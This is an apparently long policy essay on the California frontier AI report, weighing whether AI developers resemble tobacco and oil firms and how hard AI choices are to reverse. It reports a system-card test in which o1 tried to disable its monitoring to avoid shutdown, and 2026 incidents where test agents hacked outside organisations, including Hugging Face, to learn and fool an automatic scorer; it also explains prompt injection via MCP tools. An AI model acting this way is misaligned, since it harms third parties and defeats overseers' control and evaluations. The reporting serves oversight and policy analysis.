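Some commenters on the March draft of the California report thought it was unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, an objection Bommasani and colleagues record in section 6.2 of the final version. They said frontier developers publish safety reports, recruit people to attack their models before release, let anyone download some of them, and announce in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Tobacco and oil companies did little of this voluntarily.

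Whether the comparison holds depends on what AI developers know privately about risk, how strong the evidence is, what they say in public, how much they influence outside research, and whether they gain by delaying rules. They could resemble the older industries on some of these points and differ on others. The California report does not attribute those industries' motives to AI developers, and a resemblance alone would not justify doing so.

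### Public statements

The commenters' objection is strongest on public statements. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the results. Some system cards include unflattering findings. OpenAI's card for its o1 model reported a test in which the model had reason to expect a shutdown and tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases. By contrast, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson did not publish Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo on nicotine.

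The companies' leaders have also warned about their own products. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment. A few days earlier, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

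Unlike tobacco and oil companies, which publicly played down the dangers of their products, Amodei and Altman have publicly warned about AI, so "manufactured doubt" is a poor description of their statements. But a general warning can leave out the particular facts a regulator needs. For example, an executive could say that AI may be catastrophic without disclosing a recent leak from his company's test environment.

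### Selective and revocable disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish about 100 aspects of building, testing and distributing their models. In the 2024 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues use, 14 developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them, and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. Alexander Wan and colleagues published the next edition in December 2025 and reported that the average overall score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

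The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the team changed many of the questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index also measures what a company publishes, not what it knows. A company may score low because it disclosed little about its training data, rather than because it disclosed little about danger.

Developers have also delayed or skipped expected disclosures. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card, its version of a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but developers still largely decide which tests to run and how to describe them.

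A company can also withdraw a promise about its conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a reasonable argument, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if legislators had relied on the pledge instead of passing a law, the state would have had nothing to enforce.

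The disputes over unpublished research are harder to judge. In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google then fired her, while the company said she had resigned. The paper came out in March 2021. Google was controlling what its own experts could say, but it was not hiding an unknown danger, since the paper drew mostly on published work. Philip Morris went further when it made Victor DeNoble withdraw his paper on nicotine, because that paper reported new results.

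In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from its economics team. OpenAI defended the team's work. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because they would need to see the studies OpenAI chose not to publish.

Developers can also withhold information about an incident that is already public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which produced threats against some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind the behaviour. Nobody was hurt, but other developers lost the chance to learn from the incident.

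### What developers knew about the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. These incidents can show how soon a developer knew about a danger and how soon it told anyone. Most dates below for the two OpenAI cases come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents the Australian government released in November. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic cases in July.

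| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 8–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs in May and June | OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party on 16 July |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the prime minister told the public later that month | OpenAI found the case while reviewing old test and training runs |
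| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | No later than 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Meta, too, said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but the bigger problem was how long it took to find out. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini dates this message to 17 July, but Willison (2026),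 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login details it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face, the victim, had known about the attack first, but OpenAI had the records that explained it. In the tobacco and energy cases, by contrast, the company knew at least as much as the people it harmed.

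OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on earlier signs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, one of OpenAI's teams saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and testing continued after an alert in June. OpenAI's first public notice (2026) mentioned neither. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure for a fuller account three days later, and OpenAI promised a technical report.

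Hugging Face published a detailed account first, on 29 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with the short update OpenAI had posted the day before. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August and disclosed the warnings from May and June. The company conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Part of the delay was reasonable, since OpenAI was still working out what had happened, but only OpenAI could have told the public about those signals.

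Outside reviewers also corrected OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI wrote in its first notice that the agents had broken in to get the answers to a test of hacking skills. It later gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups found that the agents could already produce answers that looked correct, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because storing the answers more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

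This is good evidence that third-party assessment is useful and that it matters who sets its limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the company's response after the attack.

The Medicare case was less serious but took much longer to come out. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, although the agent reached internal file names and other data that the agency had not made public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats the usual figure of 84 days, which mixes an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. The gap was about 83 days in either time zone. OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. After finding out, it waited about four weeks before emailing the agency and spent that time "validating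 and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff noticed it nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models but left this case out, apparently because its rules put incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track".

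The Australian government was not eager for publicity either. An official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such a request can be reasonable, because early publicity may help other attackers, but it means OpenAI was not solely responsible for the public's wait in September.

SB 53 might not have sped up either disclosure. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and behaviour that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach probably falls outside it. According to The Next Web, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

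These incidents are weak evidence that developers conceal what they know, and much stronger evidence that a developer can have the relevant records for weeks without understanding them. A duty to disclose known dangers would not have helped until someone at OpenAI had read the logs.

### Strength of the evidence

Doll and Hill could interview hospital patients without a tobacco company's permission, and by the mid-1950s the harm was visible in death certificates. Frontier AI has no comparable record for its most severe risks, because nobody has observed an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people or a model that permanently escaped human control. Since there is no such finding to conceal, the lack of published proof does not suggest that developers are hiding any.

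The Hugging Face breach strengthened the evidence that AI systems can attack outsiders without instructions. Before 2026, sceptics could say this happened only in contrived experiments. In July 2026, about 700 agents took part in a real attack and, according to Axios, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The damage was limited, and the breach does not show that a larger failure would be catastrophic, but legislators no longer need forecasts to know that this kind of failure can happen.

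A developer also controls who can produce further evidence of risk, because it decides who can test its models. Anyone can buy cigarettes and study the people who smoke them, but the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was available only inside OpenAI. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its own researchers from using it. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards in its public products and let the agents do far more reasoning than customers can buy.

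These conditions affected the result. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they could reason at length about a task that might be impossible. An outside researcher testing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would have had little chance of discovering this. OpenAI has a good reason not to share a hacking model without safeguards, but when a company restricts access, even for good reasons, nobody else can investigate how the model behaves.

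A developer may also choose not to look for evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting a product's dangers in writing, because an injured customer's lawyer can use the document in court. Ford lost such a case in California, *Grimshaw v. Ford*. A law that penalises companies only for dangers they knew about gives them a reason to avoid learning about those dangers. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to assess risks and keep records of the assessments.

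A developer can publish all its evidence of risk and still mislead the public if its tests miss a danger. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model may behave better in a test than in use. Tobacco scientists did not face this problem in their experiments on mice.

### Influence over outside research

AI companies pay for a large part of the research on AI. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's study of computer science departments at four North American universities. Among the academics whose funding the Abdallas could trace, a large majority had worked for a big technology company or taken money from one.

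The Abdallas compared this with tobacco funding. The funding is comparable, but the tobacco companies' lawyers chose some research projects to help in court, and figures on funding and employment cannot show whether AI companies have done anything similar. AI companies also hire researchers to build products, which is enough to explain most of the papers.

Money is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. Casper and colleagues cite Abeba Birhane's team, who examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that the authors stressed performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Those papers are old by the field's standards, and their emphasis may reflect what computer scientists find interesting more than who paid them.

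Companies influence outside research more directly through their terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues report that many companies' terms prohibit research into safety flaws, so a researcher who finds one risks losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not punish independent testing done in good faith. Tobacco companies could attack Doll and Hill's findings, but they could not revoke the researchers' access to what they were studying.

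Developers can also pay for the tests used to evaluate their models without readers knowing. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI, became a prominent measure of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. Epoch had not previously disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. It later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Readers had assumed the test was independent, though nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access.

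Some recent evidence points the other way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, looking for "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying most of the technical material. After adjusting for comment length, the study found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited much more research and law.

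Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a route to this kind of capture. However, they did not measure private lobbying, and a company with good access to officials may not need to cite research in public comments. They also did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They counted sources without checking who had paid for the underlying research, so their result provides little evidence about the research that reaches regulators through comments.

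### Incentives to delay rules, or to seek them

AI companies earn money by releasing better models quickly, so rules that slow them down are expensive. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to give AI companies relief from state laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned for lighter regulation.

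Anthropic, by contrast, told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. AI developers' incentives are also more mixed than those of the tobacco industry, which could expect almost any effective rule to reduce sales. An AI developer that fears an accident may want to slow down but expect to lose customers if it does so alone, so it could honestly favour a rule that binds its competitors while refusing to slow down without one. This may explain how Anthropic could call for a slower pace in September after dropping its own pledge to pause in February.

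Some critics have the opposite suspicion, that AI companies exaggerate the danger. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stoking fear to bring AI under the control of a few companies. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Large companies plausibly have a motive to exaggerate, because they can afford the lawyers and auditors that regulation may require and new companies cannot. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the critics some support in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models.

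The suspicion that large AI developers want regulation to keep out small rivals fits a licensing system much better than it fits the laws California has considered. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so both put most of the burden on established companies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if it wanted to keep out small rivals. The 2026 warnings also followed real break-ins. A company could still benefit from a national law that displaced stronger state laws, as tobacco companies did from the 1965 law requiring a mild warning label, so OpenAI's call for national rules is hard to judge without the details.

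A company could overstate the risk of a distant catastrophe while playing down a fault in the product it sells now. Legislators can ask for independent testing without first deciding whether companies exaggerate or understate risks, because an outside assessor can find either.

### Whether demands for evidence cause delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper and colleagues, argues that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from being found. If legislators will not require disclosure until they have proof of harm, but the proof is in records that only disclosure would reveal, they will wait indefinitely. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

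The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also sets three quotations side by side and asks readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified about tobacco to Congress in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter to Newsom in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but similar wording can be an evasion in one case and a fair description in another. The doctor was asking for more evidence a year after the Surgeon General's report, while the members of Congress were writing about mass-casualty harms that nobody had observed.

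The more useful part of the paper distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. The categories roughly match restrictive and evidence-generating policy. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly. They list 15 process measures, from registering frontier models to reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these, a government institute for AI safety, as of February 2025.

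They expect a mistake to do little harm, since a company covered by a process rule by accident would only have extra paperwork. This is probably too optimistic. A report on a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and employees may become more guarded if a court can read what they write. Even so, legislators can fix a bad reporting rule more easily than they can undo the harm from a danger that went unnoticed.

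In 2024, Bommasani and 16 other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Two of the five later worked on the California report. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led it, had co-founded World Labs, an AI developer, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models.

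Casper and colleagues wrote before the March draft appeared, so they were not criticising the California report. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but it did not name the companies. The California report's title page lists Li and Liang under Stanford University alone and says it gives organisations only to identify people.

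The title page does not list World Labs and Together AI, an odd omission in a report that warns against leaving risk evaluation to people with a commercial interest in AI. Listing them would have helped readers judge whether those interests affected the advice. The omission does not show that they did. Li and Liang endorsed recommendations that would impose duties on AI companies, though disclosure is the kind of regulation those companies find easiest to accept.

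Bommasani and colleagues largely accept the argument. They cite *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* when they recommend evidence-generating policy, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. The two groups differ more on which developers to cover. Casper and colleagues defend using the money or computing power spent on training a model to decide who must file reports, because regulators have few other measures ready. Bommasani and colleagues say such thresholds should not be used alone, since a model that is cheap to train may also be dangerous.

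A demand for more evidence is more credible from someone who also supports a way of getting it. Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, a disclosure law. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that new rules should wait until researchers understood what risks AI added to those of existing computer systems. In 2025 his firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen backed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would probably have blocked SB 53 and the evidence it was meant to produce.

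## Whether early choices in AI will be hard to reverse

Waiting for better evidence does little harm if people can still correct a mistake once the evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues use the example of the internet to argue that the chance to correct mistakes may not last. But AI includes chatbots, model weights, communication standards and data centers, and some of these are far easier to change than others.

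How easily a choice can be reversed depends partly on who can change it, how many others must agree, how much money and effort the change takes, and whether old versions stay in use. HTTPS, for example, was fairly easy to add to the internet because a website and a browser could adopt it by themselves, while signed routes were hard to add.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who else has to act | Main cost | Do old versions stay in use? |
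|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | Customers, who adapt their software | Testing and switching | Not once every host has withdrawn them |
| Released weights | Each holder, for that copy only | Every other holder | A full recall is impossible at any price | Yes, indefinitely |
| Agent protocol | The maintainers, on paper | Makers of AI applications and operators of servers | Rewriting software | Yes, until operators upgrade or shut down |
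| Data centre | The owner | Power companies, permit offices, chip suppliers | New buildings, power lines and chips | Yes, for years or decades |
| Law | The legislature, sometimes an agency | Enough legislators, often a governor or president | Political effort, and money already spent on compliance | Until repeal or expiry |

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to retired models fail. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra protections in May 2025, lasted less than 13 months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, stayed in service for about two years.

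Models lose the lead even faster. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one number. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The technology news site The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Customers bear much of the burden when a company retires an AI model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned the automation service's users that anything they had built on Claude Opus 4 would stop working. Researchers also can no longer repeat their experiments. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges these losses but says that keeping old models available is costly and complex. The company has promised to preserve the weights, so it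 could bring a retired model back.

A flaw can persist even when models are replaced quickly, because the new model may have it too. Language models read their instructions and everything else as a single stream of text, so a model may follow commands that an attacker has placed in a web page. Researchers described this weakness, called prompt injection, in 2022. By 2026, after many new models, developers had made it harder to exploit but had not eliminated it.

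### Downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. A developer that publishes weights can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded or make those people install a safer version. Users can also train away many of the model's refusals at little cost.

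In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but others stayed in circulation. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models for more safety tests, noting that the weights couldn't be pulled back once they were out. OpenAI released the models in August. Nine months later the data company Snowflake dropped both from its own service, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Snowflake's customers had to switch to other models, but anyone who had the files could keep using them.

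A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them, but if it hosts the model first, it can still release the weights later. This is a good reason to host a new model for some months before releasing it, if somebody uses the time to look for dangers. Release can still be the right choice, because outside researchers can study released weights without permission and repeat an experiment years later. Bommasani and colleagues also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. By that standard, another release adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public.

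Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by withdrawing a hosted one. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Some comparisons suggest a longer delay. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.4 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was eight months older, though both scores have margins of error of several points. If a company withdraws a dangerous hosted model, anyone will probably be able to download one about as capable in less than a year.

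### Agent protocols

The closest parallel to the early internet is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software, which Anthropic published in November 2024. If a user asks an AI application to find a customer's last order, the application connects to an MCP server, a program that gives access to the order database, and requests a list of its tools. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, and the application adds these to the model's input. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends the request to the server. The server carries it out and returns the result, which the application adds to the model's input. The server may run on the user's computer or a remote one.

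At launch, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no built-in way to verify who was making a request. Its *Overview* (2024) described authentication and authorization as "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and left developers to add their own. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) links the omission to MCP's origins as a tool for local use, where the user already controls both ends of the connection. The internet's designers had also started with a small group of trusted machines.

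MCP's maintainers changed course much sooner than the internet's designers did. In March 2025, they added a framework based on OAuth, a common method that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password (Model Context Protocol, 2025, March change list). In June, they required client programs, the parts of AI applications that connect to servers, to specify which server a login token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June change list). The next big revision, announced on 28 July 2026, tightened the checks on where a login code comes from (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

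These rules apply only to servers whose operators choose to use them. Authorization is optional according to the Model Context Protocol authorization page, and the July announcement listed no general requirement among its changes.

### What the security studies measured

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 41% overstates the danger. But one exposed more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

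Adding OAuth did not make a server safe. The team fully tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They could not test servers behind strict company controls, so the best-protected servers may have fewer flaws.

Later studies give different percentages because they measured different things. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but some of those may have used fixed keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used a pattern-matching program to scan the source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry, and flagged 9.6% for accepting network connections from anyone. A manual check confirmed 30 of 42 such warnings, so the real share is nearer 7%. A low figure is unsurprising, since many registered servers run only on the user's own computer.

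Kraishan also found a problem that authentication would not solve. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different internet host under the same registered name, and MCP does not notify existing users of the change. Most of these moves were presumably innocent. But the registry keeps no record of what each tool does, so a server that people already trusted could start sending harmful instructions to their models without any sign of it there.

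### How far MCP is locked in

Individual servers often disappear or stop working quickly. Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over about three months. The standard changes more slowly, because somebody has to update each program that uses it. The maintainers introduced a new way of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but by August only 95 of 341 client programs supported it, according to *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025).

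Even so, the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was a major redesign. It removed the opening exchange and the sessions that earlier versions used, so that any copy of a server could answer any request. The maintainers said in their post on the draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this needed a clean break, but that they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They promised to keep any feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, says that before then there was no formal policy and breaking changes could arrive without warning.

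The new policy protects people who build on MCP, but it also slows later corrections. By July, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Such counts usually include automatic and repeated downloads, so they are a poor measure of the number of users, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads rose fourfold during the year.

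A few large companies could still force a change. AlgeriaTech's *From Experimental Spec to Infrastructure Layer* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's founders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its members. These companies make many of the most popular AI applications. If they blocked their applications from connecting to remote servers that lack authentication, most server operators would have to add it, as websites adopted HTTPS when browsers began labelling sites without it insecure.

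Longer chains will be harder to secure. Of the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 passed requests on to another service, which had to rely on the server to have checked the user's permission. Agents can also hand work to one another. SerpApi, a company that sells search data, explains that MCP connects agents to tools, while Google's A2A protocol connects agents to each other. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" listing what it can do and how callers must identify themselves. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. If one agent in a chain fails to check who is making a request, the agents after it may act on a false one. Internet routing is similar, because full protection of a path depends on every network along it.

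### Data centres

Building a data centre commits its owner to a place, a supply of electricity and a stock of chips, but not to a particular AI system, because the owner can load a different model within hours. Power lines and buildings last for decades, and the largest cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. So if a government decided that AI chips should have a new security feature built into the hardware, the old chips would remain in use for years.

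A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site also has a strong political reason to oppose any rule that would leave it idle. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly exclude the environmental effects of data centres from their report, although few decisions about AI will have physical effects that last as long as those of building one.

### Isolation and control in 2026

The California report concedes that AI allows more isolated testing and more control over deployment than the internet did. The 2026 Hugging Face attack weakens the point about isolation, because it began in a test environment. Running the test on a computer with no outside connection would have prevented the attack, but a realistic test of an agent often needs websites, software downloads and other services, and each connection gives the agent a possible way out.

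The point about control held up better. OpenAI shut down the prototype that led the attack, and nobody could have withdrawn the Internet Protocol that way. But shutting down a model cannot undo a break-in, and OpenAI could not have shut the prototype down if it had already released the weights.

The California report also advised governments to expect previously isolated AI systems to begin interacting across networks. This was already happening when the report came out in June 2025, seven months after MCP's launch. The Hugging Face attack, too, involved many agents at once. Testing an agent alone is less informative when agents interact, because one that behaves well by itself may behave differently among hundreds of others.

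The forecast rests on a strange claim by Bommasani and colleagues that the internet's early designers "optimized for systems acting in isolation", though the designers' main goal was to connect existing networks. The phrase fits MCP better, since many early MCP servers ran only on the user's own computer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change most new technologies early on, but do not yet know what harm those technologies will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and recommended choosing technologies that people can monitor cheaply and correct without great loss.

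Released model weights fit the dilemma closely. The developer loses control of the copies once the weights are released, but some of the model's abilities may become clear only when many people use it. Hosted models largely avoid the problem, because the developer can still change them after learning what they do.

MCP fits this pattern only partly. It was easy to change in November 2024, but ignorance was not the main obstacle. OAuth had been in wide use for over a decade, and the first specification said that ways to add authentication were under consideration. More research would therefore have done little to speed up the fix, though a requirement might have. A requirement would also have created extra work. The MCP maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which people running a tool on their own computer did not need. Limiting the requirement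 to remote servers would have avoided much of that work.

### Early rules can persist too

Legislators who act early also know little, and their mistakes can last. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it with heavy steam engines in mind. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but kept light motor cars under the old limits until 1896, about ten years after the first petrol cars. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it, particularly if it keeps out new competitors.

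AI laws that rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, could go out of date much faster. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates show how loosely compute now tracks ability:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
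|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

The margins of error for all four scores overlap, but Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If the estimates are right, only Grok 4 was above California's threshold, and both Chinese models were below Europe's. Epoch calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and its estimate for DeepSeek is too close to 10²⁵ to be sure the model was below it. The index also measures general ability rather than danger.

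A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models and catch ordinary ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years, so developers could build equally capable models well below a 10²⁶ threshold. Meanwhile, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the most advanced models grows about fourfold a year. A company that trained its models with 10²⁵ operations and kept up with that growth would cross 10²⁶ in about 1.7 years, even if its models were no longer unusual. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want legislators to be able to change both the threshold's value and what it measures.

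An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again. When the 1965 cigarette law's bar on requiring warnings in advertisements ran out in mid-1969, federal agencies were ready to act. Congress responded with a stronger warning on packets and a ban on broadcast advertising, though it also gave the companies broader protection from state rules. But legislators can keep renewing a temporary rule. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

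When legislators cannot agree, a rule with an expiry date lapses, so its opponents can win by stalling, while a rule with only a review date stays in force. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without passing a new law. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

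## Whether three cases can justify acting early

Both an unregulated technology and an early rule can become hard to change, so a legislator cannot decide whether to act based on the risk of permanence alone. Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting. They write that the three histories show the importance of "taking steps now to bolster transparency", even when the causal links to later harm "are not fully definitive".

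They do not set their argument out in steps, but it appears to run like this:

1. Delay made the harm worse in the three cases.
2. Earlier action was feasible and would have helped.
3. Frontier AI shares the features that made this so.
4. Governments should therefore act early on frontier AI.

### How far each case carries the argument

| Premise | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Delay worsened the harm | Tobacco: people kept dying of a disease that researchers had already linked to smoking | Internet: estimates of losses do not separate the effects of early design from other causes |
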